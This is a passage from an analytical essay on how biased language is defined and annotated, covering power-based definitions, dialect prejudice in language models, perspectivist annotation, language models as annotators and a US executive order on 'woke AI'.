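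Havens and colleagues have not been consistent about who biased language can harm. In 2020, they wrote that the people harmed will be "those excluded from the most powerful social group". In 2022, they quoted the same definition but wrote that gender-biased language may harm "a person of any gender". The two statements would be compatible if language could harm a man only by targeting something else about him, such as being gay, but the later one includes no such condition. The 2022 annotation instructions also treat men and women nearly alike, since they count the unnamed husband of "Mrs. Elizabeth Smith" as an omission. Anyone using the labels to count harm to minoritised genders would first have to remove such cases.

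A man insulted for his schooling could reasonably ask why the insult doesn't count as bias. Supporters of the definition can reply that the remark is rude and prejudiced but doesn't do the particular kind of harm they want to identify.

People have had a similar argument about the word "racism". In The Spoke's *Coming to Grips with Racism*, an African American historian defines it as "racial prejudice + institutional power". On this view, anyone can be racially prejudiced, but prejudice without power is not racism. An article reposted by Films for Action (2016) attributes a similar view to several writers, including the psychologist Beverly Daniel Tatum. In *Defining Racism*, Tatum says that in almost every audience she meets someone who thinks racism is a thing of the past, despite evidence of discrimination in housing and bank lending. A definition that mentioned only personal hostility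 would make such discrimination easy to overlook.

The philosopher Jorge Garcia takes the opposite view, that racism is essentially ill will towards people because of their race, which somebody with no power can feel. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he thinks institutional racism can exist without harming anyone. Tommie Shelby replies that ill will is not enough and that racism is an ideology, a set of beliefs that legitimises the subordination and exploitation of a race. Shelby's account is closer to the power-based definition of biased language, although it concerns the social effects of beliefs, not how much power each believer has.

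Lawrence Blum, in *Racism* (2002), argues that people use "racism" for almost anything that goes wrong over race, which makes race harder to talk about. He would keep the word for a few serious wrongs and use terms such as "racial insensitivity" and "racial ignorance" for others. This partly helps supporters of the power-based definition, who could likewise keep "biased" for one kind of wrong and call the boarding-school remark "prejudiced".

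But Blum also wants a definition to be continuous with past uses of the word, and the power-based definition does badly on this criterion. People have long called referees and juries biased without thinking about social hierarchies. If an archive announced that the boarding-school remark was "not biased", most readers would probably think the archive was calling the remark fair.

The two sides in the dispute over how to define racism disagree less than they seem to. Both can accept that a powerless person may despise others for their race and that doing so is wrong. They disagree about whether to call this racism, and perhaps about how serious the wrong is.

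Another reply to the objection is that dominance depends on context. One person may be both dominant and minoritised, so an insult to a man or a rich person isn't automatically outside the definition. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, give an example from speech recognition. Several studies found that programs made more errors on men's speech than on women's. In one collection of broadcast news, the women were more often presenters who spoke formally, while the men were more often interviewees who spoke spontaneously.

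A statistical definition would simply count this as bias against men. But Markl and McNulty also cite research on commercial programs, where the gap between men and women was much larger among Black speakers. Being a man does not make a Black speaker dominant when his phone misunderstands him.

If power is judged by setting, someone could choose whichever setting gave the verdict they wanted. A boy might be bullied for his upper-class accent at a school in a poor town and later benefit from it at a law firm. Researchers who use an asymmetric definition should therefore name the setting before they start labelling.

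### Prejudice against a dialect

In African-American English, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" means that the speaker usually feels this way. Neither that sentence nor its standard equivalent demeans anyone, but a language model may produce different judgments of the two speakers.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models this way, comparing the adjectives they associated with the speakers of texts in each dialect. GPT-4's top five adjectives included "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when only the dialect indicated race. A later version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, also reports tests with Appalachian English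 and noisy text, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the results.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 pairs of short texts and asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when a text was in African-American English.

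| Question | Change in "yes" answers | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |

Someone could defend the first answer as an accurate report of what American employers consider professional. That defence doesn't work for judgments of intelligence, because both versions have the same meaning and dialect is not evidence of intelligence.

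Törnberg also changed the names in otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models were more likely, by three points on average, to call a person hireable if the name was typical of Black Americans. He suggests that developers have corrected the kind of discrimination that is easiest to check for. A company that tested its software only with names might conclude that the software slightly favoured Black applicants, and then reject those who wrote in African-American English.

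Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The ratings differed more between dialects when a model was given both tweets together, as it might be when ranking applicants, although other versions of one of the models did not consistently show this increase. The difference was also larger when the researchers told the models which dialect each tweet was in. They present this as contrary to the earlier finding that models are more positive when race is explicit, but the two findings could both be true because the researchers named the dialect, not the race. Developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans without training them to respect African-American English.

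The power-based definition doesn't count any of these texts as biased. This seems deliberate, since Havens and colleagues use Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition for biased systems. The power-based definition applies when a model writes that a speaker sounds lazy, but if the model only ranks the speaker lower in a list, there is no wording to assess, and Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition is needed instead.

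The link between the two definitions is incomplete, though. Havens and colleagues write that systems "built on biased language" become biased, but a system can also become biased because its developers had too little of some people's language to train it on. Markl and McNulty describe how companies train speech recognition on recordings of their own customers, who may not be typical of the population. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African-American English accounts for 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. Nobody knows the right share, since many speakers of the dialect write in standard English. Still, deleting every demeaning phrase from the datasets would not add any documents in the dialect.

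Statistical definitions can also miss prejudice against ways of speaking. Markl and McNulty discuss software that ranks job applicants after learning from interviews with people whom employers hired. Suppose employers have always preferred a certain way of speaking, and the software predicts their preferences equally well for every group. The software would show no error disparity, but applicants who had never had the chance to learn that way of speaking would still be at a disadvantage. The power-based approach suits this case better because it directs attention to who set the standard.

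### Compliments, slurs and caste

"Asians are naturally good at maths" is a compliment, but it also simplifies the people it describes. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms*, argue that such stereotypes lead others to resent Asians for achieving too much and to assume that they lack social skills. People who don't live up to the stereotype may suffer as well. A test of association with pleasant words would presumably miss these harms and find a bias in the group's favour. Even the power-based definition can seem to treat the remark as favouring Asians, since it defines biased language as privileging people through words that "favor their identity".

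Törnberg's experiment with names found this combination in language models. Of the 19 models, 17 rated people with Asian names as more intelligent than people with names typical of white Americans, but 18 rated them as less confident and 17 as less suited to leadership. The average differences were only three or four points, and few were statistically significant for any one model. The agreement between models is still suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between 19 independent models would be, because these models probably learned from much of the same text.

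The power-based definition explains what is wrong with the compliment. People who expect Asian employees to be clever but poor leaders will hire them as engineers and promote somebody else. An annotator who looks only for insults would miss this harm. Cercas Curry and colleagues warn that annotators may not recognise flattering stereotypes as harmful. They give the example "women need to be protected", which sounds kind but presents women as weaker.

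Slurs create the opposite risk, that annotators or programs will flag harmless wording. A person who says "I'm queer and proud of it" is rejecting the contempt that the word once expressed. The sentence doesn't reinforce anyone's unfair power over queer people, so the power-based definition correctly excludes it, whereas a program that only counted slurs would flag it as an insult.

Quotation raises a similar problem, because a writer can use the same word to repeat a judgement or to report it. Havens and colleagues mention research on Library of Congress subject headings that represented people who weren't heterosexual as "deviations". An archivist who files a gay man's letters under that heading today is repeating the judgement, while one who writes that the library used to file such letters there is reporting it, and historians need the report.

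A quoted slur can still hurt the person who reads it. Cercas Curry and colleagues separate the prejudice a statement expresses from the offence it causes and from whether it belongs in a particular setting. They point out that gendered slurs may be out of place in a public debate but appropriate in research on swearing. An archive could therefore decide that a quotation isn't biased and still warn visitors about it.

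It is unclear whether annotators can apply these distinctions consistently. The Edinburgh annotators never found a reclaimed word to label as Empowering, so their dataset has no examples from which a program could learn to tell a reclaimed slur from an insult.

Caste is difficult for another reason. An outsider may not notice any reference to a group. A British annotator would probably read "vegetarian families only" as a rule about cooking, while many readers in Mumbai would understand it as a way to keep out Muslims and Dalits. The power-based definition covers this in principle, since it mentions no particular group and Havens and colleagues say that bias may harm people because of any identity characteristic. They also tell researchers to find out who is dominant in the setting they study, which in India would mean asking about caste.

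Annotators who rely on familiar British or American categories will still miss caste bias. Suppose a Brahmin manager in London writes that a Dalit engineer "comes from the wrong sort of family". A form that records ethnicity would describe both men as Asian, so the remark would look like a quarrel within one minoritised group. Statistical definitions have the same weakness, because researchers have to know that caste matters before they can add caste-linked surnames to a word list.

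Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between people whom a broad category would group together. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared versions of 260 sentences in standard American English, African-American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. It measured how likely ten models were to apply various adjectives to the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign" for a neighbour, while Nigerian Standard English made negative adjectives less likely on average in all three settings. Speakers of the two Nigerian varieties can share a nationality and a race, but Nigerian Standard English is the language of educated, formal settings, and many people dismiss Pidgin as broken English. An audit that compared only Black speakers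 with white ones would miss this difference.

These results need some caution because a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them, and the average effects were small. Pidgin also made positive adjectives more likely in every setting, and it raised the likelihood of "loud" and "quiet" by almost the same amount, which looks more like misreading Pidgin than bias against its speakers. Abdullah and Orji also conclude that models become biased against Nigerian Standard English when they judge neighbours and roommates. But the average they rely on combines positive and negative adjectives, and it fell mainly because the negative ones became less likely, which is good for the speaker.

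### Slanted articles and lopsided collections

People who call an article biased often mean that it takes sides. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) studied this kind of bias in Wikipedia, which requires articles to represent significant published views fairly and in proportion. They collected edits meant to make articles neutral and classified a sample of 100.

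Of these changes, 57 dealt with framing bias, in which a writer uses subjective or one-sided words, such as "McMansions" for large houses. The other 43 dealt with epistemological bias, in which the wording subtly affects whether readers believe something. "Kuypers claimed that the press favours liberal views" invites doubt, whereas "Kuypers stated" does not. "He realized" implies that what follows is true.

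None of this has to involve a social group. The owners of large houses are not a minoritised group, and the doubt about Kuypers may have nothing to do with who he is, so the power-based definition would call neither sentence biased. A statistical definition can deal with some of these cases. If a newspaper used "claimed" to report 60% of trade unions' statements and 20% of employers' statements, the difference would be easy to measure. But it would not show that the newspaper was wrong, since the unions might have made more doubtful statements.

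Judging epistemological bias generally requires knowledge of the topic. Recasens and colleagues point out that the verb "realized," for example, is unbiased if everyone accepts what follows it. Their program had to find the biased word in a sentence that an editor had already marked. Its first guess was right 34% of the time, and people did only slightly better. *Seeing Like an AI (2024)* reports that language models largely failed to distinguish biased edits from neutral ones and seemed to rely on clues such as highly subjective adjectives. Newer models may do better.

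Supporters of the power-based definition could say that political slant is a separate subject, and the Wikipedia data give this some support. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) adds a third category, demographic bias, and reports that framing accounts for 57.7% of a larger set of edits and epistemological bias for 25.0%. That leaves at most about 17% for demographic bias, so Wikipedia's editors and the Edinburgh team seem to be working mostly on different problems.

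However, Havens and colleagues consider slant a type of bias, since they suggest a website's ratings of news outlets as a guide to political bias. Their definition of biased language doesn't cover slant, which looks like a gap rather than a deliberate exclusion.

The gap also affects texts about power. One edit that Recasens and colleagues discuss changed "Israeli forces liberated the eastern half of Jerusalem" to "captured". The verb affects whether one people's control over a place seems rightful, which is the kind of effect that the first part of the power-based definition describes. But "liberated" doesn't dehumanise or judge the people who live there, or otherwise describe their identity, so on a strict reading it doesn't meet the harm part of the definition.

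Wikipedia's standard can't simply replace the power-based one. An article that represents published views in proportion will reproduce any imbalance in who gets published. If colonisers wrote nearly all the published accounts of a colonial war, a neutral summary of those accounts could still be biased under the power-based definition.

The definition also leaves out patterns that appear only across a whole collection. An entry that begins "He studied medicine at Edinburgh" is harmless, and so is each of a thousand entries like it. Havens and colleagues would still see a large surplus of "he" in the collection as a sign of bias, even though no phrase in it fits their definition.

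They deal with the problem by counting names. In the 714 files that the lead annotator labelled, the merged dataset marks about 6,400 names as masculine, 2,000 as feminine and 12,500 as unknown, because the description gives no clue to the person's gender. The true ratio could therefore be quite different from three to one, and some people appear many times. But the figures give archivists a reason to look for women among the unknown names, one they would not get from reading entries one at a time.

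The simplest fix would be to apply the definition to bodies of text as well as to phrases. Researchers would then need to choose a baseline, as a statistical definition also requires, and decide which imbalances matter. Considering power could help with the second task. For example, a catalogue that mentions women mainly as wives is a more serious problem than one that mentions far more sopranos than tenors, because the second imbalance is unlikely to lower anyone's standing.

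### Does the definition also cover too much?

The opposite complaint is that the definition counts too much language as biased. The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" to describe how psychologists have widened concepts such as trauma, bullying and prejudice to include new kinds of case and milder ones. The concept of biased language has arguably widened in a similar way, from insults to omissions, and from slurs to milder remarks such as the one that Dr Anderson's return to medicine "just wasn't to be".

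Blum has a similar worry about what he calls "conceptual inflation". If the same word describes both a slur and a slightly careless biography, readers may stop taking the word seriously, or assume that every cataloguer whose work an archive revises was a bigot.

Haslam himself thinks concept creep has mixed results, and some of his critics are more positive about it. A concept may widen because people have noticed a wrong they used to ignore. Many legal systems once held that a husband could not rape his wife, and the wider concept of rape is plainly better. Blum, in *What Do Accounts of "Racism" Do?*, also observes that many people think racism mostly ended with the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Some people can overuse a word while others hardly notice what it describes.

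Including omissions in the definition seems justified. Archive staff identified omissions as a problem themselves, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with the description of the Picasso portrait without counting them. Including minor cases is harder to defend because the definition doesn't distinguish them from serious ones. More specific labels would help, as would a separate rating of how much harm a phrase is likely to do.

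The part of the definition about power should also keep the concept from becoming too broad, but only if annotators apply it. The Edinburgh instructions did not ask them to. An archive with too many flagged entries could start by asking its annotators to name the unfair inequality that each phrase reinforces, and removing the label from phrases where they can't.

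## Whose judgement should settle whether a text is biased?

Someone in the University of Edinburgh's archival records called themselves a "Highland traveler". People now consider the term derogatory, and a present-day member of the community asked the archive to change it to "Gypsy Roma Traveler" in its catalogue. At a workshop Havens and colleagues held with heritage staff, a participant recalled the request and asked whether the decision belonged to "the current community" or to "the person whose own voice it is".

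The power-based definition doesn't show whose preference should count, because both people belong to the same minoritised group. Keeping the old term may demean living people, while replacing it would override how someone chose to describe themselves.

Another participant said trans people in historical records used words for themselves that are now offensive, and wanted to keep those words as part of trans history. Words can also become more or less offensive over time. "Mistress" was once neutral or positive, and "queer" was once only an insult, so an archive that follows current usage may have to revise its catalogue again in 20 years. The participants agreed to include as many terms as possible and explain them, although they worried that this would make entries clumsy.

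That is a sensible policy for an archive with room for both terms. But somebody still has to choose which term goes in the title, and a program that learns to detect bias usually needs one label for each text. The decision could be left to each annotator, to whoever writes the guidelines, to people with relevant lived experience, or to experts and affected communities together.

### Every annotator

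Perspectivism is the view that when annotators disagree, researchers should keep their different judgements instead of reducing them to one correct answer. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues proposed it in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) as an alternative to datasets in which a majority vote decides each label.

The best argument against settling the question by majority vote is that the minority may know more. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that researchers confuse two meanings of a "biased" annotator. If the average label counts as the truth, anyone whose labels are far from it is statistically biased. But that person may understand the text better than the others, in which case the average may be the prejudiced answer. Suppose nine British annotators see nothing wrong with "vegetarian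 families only", and a tenth, from Mumbai, marks it as a way to exclude Muslims and Dalits. A majority vote would discard the tenth annotator's label, even though only that annotator knew how the phrase is used.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of annotation "descriptive" because the labels describe what people believe. As with a survey, researchers may need dozens or hundreds of annotators for each text to represent a population, and they can't easily tell a sincere difference of opinion from a mistake.

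Programs that learn to predict individual annotators may also do worst with the people whose views perspectivists most want to preserve. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several types of program on a large collection of datasets. The programs were generally better at predicting annotators who tended to agree with others, so the annotator from Mumbai would probably be harder to predict than the other nine.

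An archive that surveys its readers might learn that 40% of them object to a phrase and still not know whether to change it. Röttger and colleagues describe one proposal, "jury learning", in which a program predicts how a group of annotators with specified characteristics would judge a text. This could help, but someone still has to decide which characteristics the annotators should have.

### Whoever writes the guidelines

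Röttger and colleagues contrast descriptive annotation with "prescriptive" annotation, where annotators apply a single standard from detailed guidelines, whatever their own views. A social media company needs this if it wants moderators to enforce its content policy consistently. Disagreement then means that an annotator has made a mistake or that the guidelines need work. Having the standard in writing also helps because people can challenge it.

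The researchers compared the two approaches by having 60 annotators in the UK label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They chose tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and split the new annotators into three groups of 20, each with different instructions. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
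|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed criteria for hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given the one-sentence definition of hate speech, as speech that is abusive and targets a protected group or its members, agreed with each other no more than people who relied on their own feelings. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the power-based definition without further guidance, because that definition is also one sentence and its terms are at least as hard to interpret.

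High agreement among annotators shows that they are applying the same standard, but that standard may be bad. If guidelines said that only slurs are biased, annotators would probably agree very well, and they would all accept "Picasso and his mistress". Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them. People also can't challenge a standard they haven't seen. The researchers mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021.

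Röttger and colleagues say that neither approach is better for every purpose, but they advise researchers to choose one. The Edinburgh dataset combines the two. Its annotators followed written instructions, but the team kept nearly all the labels for stereotypes and omissions, even conflicting ones, so it is hard to know whether a given label reflects the instructions or one annotator's opinion.

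### People with lived experience

Cercas Curry and colleagues object to treating every view of racism or sexism as equally valid. They argue that racism and sexism are facts about a culture, and that only offence is subjective. Stereotypes are shared beliefs that researchers can catalogue, and people can recognise one without believing it. Someone who takes no offence at "women need to be protected" can still see that it relies on a stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore recommend asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, and asking separately about offence.

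On the account of Cercas Curry and colleagues, the stereotype is in the text regardless of who reads it. This avoids an odd consequence of perspectivism. If a text were only as sexist as its annotators thought, recruiting annotators who were more sexist would make the text less sexist.

They attribute much of the disagreement among annotators to differences in ability. People who have never experienced a prejudice may fail to notice it, and guidelines can't replace a lifetime of experience. They trace this view to Sandra Harding's standpoint theory, as does *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024). It is stronger than the idea the Edinburgh team took from Harding, that research should begin from the lives of excluded people.

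As evidence, Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a study by Larimore and colleagues, which they say found white annotators far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. But researchers need to know the right answers to call one group less competent rather than just different. If they take those answers from the Black annotators, the comparison can't also show that the Black annotators were right.

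People can also agree that a stereotype exists but disagree about whether a text expresses it. British culture certainly contains the stereotype that women care about housekeeping, but the workshop participants couldn't agree on whether the description of Florence Baillie's press cuttings relied on it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) argues more broadly that people judge hate speech by different laws, histories and norms, so no single way of operationalising it can capture the whole concept.

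People with similar experience disagree too. The five Edinburgh annotators were all women, and they often disagreed about stereotypes of women. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested the role of experience more directly. They asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate the harm in ambiguous posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. They recruited half of them for direct experience of the subject, such as having migrated.

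People with experience found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but their harm ratings were not detectably different from those of people without it. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 61% of the time. The researchers designed the posts so that people with experience would plausibly read them differently, which should have made a difference easier to find.

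Munir and colleagues also had some participants talk to a chatbot about their own experiences before rating the posts. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others, but they agreed even less (an alpha of 0.07 instead of 0.11). Thinking about their lives seems to have led them to different readings of the posts. Some participants may also have rated harm higher because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The study is small and the posts are artificial, but it gives little reason to expect people with experience to agree.

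Researchers who can't recruit annotators for their experience often rely on characteristics such as age and gender, which are poor substitutes. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that giving a program this information did not significantly improve its predictions of how individual annotators would label toxic comments. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) mostly found no significant differences between men's and women's annotations on four tasks, although none involved hate speech.

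Combinations of annotator characteristics may matter more than any single one. In two datasets, *Who and What?* (2026) found no reliable effect of any single characteristic, but it found that older conservatives gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A researcher who compared only age groups could miss both differences. Race sometimes matters by itself. Fleisig and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that race helps predict disagreement about hate speech, while gender and education do not.

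Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that belonging to the targeted group may not be enough, and that it is probably impossible to recruit annotators who can recognise every instance of prejudice, or even to know what characteristics such people would have. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because researchers can't defer to the right annotators if they can't identify them. Their argument is still a good reason to ask the annotator from Mumbai to explain her label before nine others outvote her.

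### Experts and communities together

Cercas Curry and colleagues also recommend involving subject experts, such as feminist scholars and activists, at every stage of annotation. Combining experts with affected communities suits the "Highland traveler" case because each can answer a different part of the question. An archivist can establish what the person called themselves and when. Members of the community know how the term sounds today, and a historian might know whether the modern term covers the same people. The archive could then quote the person's own term and use the community's preferred term in its own description.

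Consultation won't always produce such a neat compromise. Havens and colleagues conclude that an approach one community prefers may harm another, and members of a single community may also disagree. The person who contacted the archive may not have spoken for most Travellers. If a disagreement remains, the archive will have to decide, so consultation reduces its power less than it might seem to. The archive could at least publish its reasons so that people could challenge them.

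Consultation also takes time, often from people who have already had to explain themselves many times. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting more opinions from minoritised people can burden them without giving them better services in return. They also point out that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly. Archive staff are short of time too. One workshop participant said that finding out what part a woman played in her husband's work could take a three-year PhD, while the cataloguer has six months for the whole collection.

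An archive therefore can't consult a community about every entry. It could consult people about the guidelines, and go back to them about difficult cases such as "Highland traveler". Even then, some of the wording is outside its control, because boards decide which terms belong in cataloguing standards. Another participant asked who sits on those boards.

### The annotators or the definition?

Whether to consult people about the guidelines or the labels depends partly on which affects the results more. Two studies seem to have opposite findings on this.

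In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which includes denying that racial inequality exists, rated anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57). So did conservatives (r = −0.44). Black participants found these posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5), but did not rate them as significantly more racist.

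In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Racist beliefs again predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but political leaning did not reliably predict them. Conservatives did rate posts in African-American English as more racist. These results are awkward for perspectivists, because if they treat every view as valid, their datasets will include the views of people who deny that racial inequality exists. But excluding those people means deciding in advance which attitudes disqualify an annotator.

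In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Martin Wessel and colleagues randomly assigned different definitions of bias to 354 Americans, who each read six news articles from a set of 300. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that an article contained each of four kinds of bias. The table gives the average ratings for two of the four.

| Kind of bias | What the definition was about | Average rating |
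|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Loaded word choice | 3.77 |
| Linguistic | Grammar that hides who is responsible | 3.40 |
| Linguistic | Demeaning labels | 2.97 |
| Gender | Whom the article quotes and treats as experts | 2.33 |
| Gender | Stereotyped traits | 2.02 |
| Gender | Irrelevant details about looks or family | 2.03 |

Definitions had smaller effects on ratings of political bias and of "context" bias, which includes leaving out relevant facts. Participants' political orientation and attitudes to gender had almost no effect, at most 0.10 points.

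The definition about demeaning labels is closest to the harm part of the power-based definition, and it produced the lowest ratings for linguistic bias. An archive that switched from looking for loaded words to looking for demeaning ones might therefore report less bias in the same catalogue.

There are several possible reasons why attitudes mattered so much in one study and so little in the other:

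- Sap and colleagues deliberately gave no definition of racism. Participants had to use their own, and people who deny that racial inequality exists probably have a narrower one.
- They also matched the attitudes to the texts, by comparing racist beliefs with ratings of anti-Black posts. Wessel and colleagues compared more general attitudes with ratings of varied news articles.
- The news articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If conservatives saw more bias in left-wing articles and liberals saw more in right-wing ones, the two effects could cancel out in the average.
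- In the first study, Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over several posts of the same type. This removes some random variation and makes correlations with attitudes easier to see.

To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to receive no definition, a short definition or detailed guidelines, and have them all rate the same anti-Black posts. If definitions reduce the influence of attitudes, the correlation between ratings and racist beliefs should be weakest in the group with detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that a short definition might change little. Even detailed guidelines may not be enough, since Sap and colleagues mention bias against African-American English in datasets whose annotators had detailed definitions.

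The results of Wessel and colleagues also don't rule out that the choice of annotators matters. When two people rated the same article under the same definition, their ratings differed by 1.36 points on average across the four kinds of bias, more than the 0.80 points between the highest and lowest averages for linguistic bias. Agreement under a single definition, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for political bias, but only 0.18 for context bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. Some of this disagreement may be carelessness, which can't be measured because nobody rated the same article twice.

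For a single article, the choice of reader can matter more than the choice of definition. Over thousands of ratings, differences between readers tend to cancel out, but the effect of the definition remains. An archivist who is unsure about one entry should therefore ask several people to read it, while one who wants to announce that 30% of a catalogue is biased should worry more about the definition.

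If the definition has more influence on the totals, whoever writes it has much power over the results. A varied team of annotators can't fully correct a definition that ignores what matters to the people in the texts. For example, annotators who are told to look only for demeaning labels have no reason to mark a catalogue that barely mentions women, even if they notice the omission. People from affected communities therefore need a say in the wording of the definition before labelling starts.

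Wessel and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact text of their definitions. This matters most for borderline cases, because changing the definition generally moved the ratings of articles in the middle of the scale more than those at either end.

They also found that making a definition longer had little effect, although the detailed guidelines for hate speech succeeded. The difference may be that they only added explanation and examples of the same idea to their longer definitions, and deliberately left out difficult cases. Guidelines are probably more useful when they include rules for those cases, such as whether a woman's title and surname count as a full name.

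### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text because models are cheaper and faster than people. Wessel and colleagues had four models rate all 300 articles under every definition. The table shows the largest difference, in points, that changing the definition made to the average rating.

| Annotator | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
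| People | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The models' ratings changed more with the definition than people's did, except for Llama's gender bias ratings, which were close to 1 for almost every article under all the definitions. The researchers suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, while models follow the wording more literally. Two of these models are small and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

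Literal reading could be an advantage in prescriptive annotation, where the aim is to apply somebody's standard consistently, but it gives even more influence to whoever writes the instructions. Using a model that only returns ratings also removes a source of criticism, because annotators and archive staff can say that a label makes no sense, as the workshop participants did about "Elizabeth II". The four models' reported confidence also stayed nearly constant, even when their ratings changed with the definition.

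Using one model to check another may not help much, because two models can agree closely while both depart from human judgement in the same way. Correlations between GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, but those between models and people ranged only from 0.26 to 0.51. People's disagreements with each other probably account for part of that gap, since no model can closely match inconsistent ratings. The models also gave lower bias ratings, averaging between 2.09 and 2.45, compared with 3.11 for people.

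Researchers cannot easily use a model in place of people with lived experience, either. Munir and colleagues cite research in which a model told to answer as a particular kind of person reproduced only a small part of the variation among real annotators. Models may also have prejudices that affect their judgements, such as the covert prejudice against speakers of African-American English that Hofmann and colleagues found.

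A language model could still help apply guidelines that archivists and communities had written together. People would need to check some of the entries it passed as well as those it flagged, because they could not find what the guidelines had missed by checking only the flagged entries.

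## What happens when governments and companies define bias?

Governments and large companies write definitions of bias that affect far more people than a research dataset does. None of the main definitions is based on power relations. The US government lists one of the ideas behind the power-based definition as part of an ideology that it says distorts AI.

### The US government

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which limits the language models that federal agencies may buy. It doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. Agencies may buy only models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

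- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

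One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. People with very different politics could agree that those pictures were inaccurate. But the order's description of DEI goes well beyond inaccuracy to include discrimination by race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality. Havens and colleagues drew on intersectionality for their work on biased language, so a model trained to judge text by their definition might not satisfy the order.

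The rule exempts judgments that a user prompts, so a federal archivist could still ask a model to find catalogue entries that reinforce unfair power. The order also lets companies disclose ideological judgments through documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Murray-Rust and colleagues make a similar proposal, that people should ask what perspective a model's output reflects, but they doubt that any perspective is unbiased.

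In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Its director's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must put the principles into new contracts for language models and give staff a way to report outputs that violate them. Suppliers must provide a channel for feedback and basic documents, including a usage policy. Agencies can also request the results of a supplier's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no pass mark and lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

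Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right, because a company that chooses its own test prompts can leave out the ones its model handles badly, even without meaning to.

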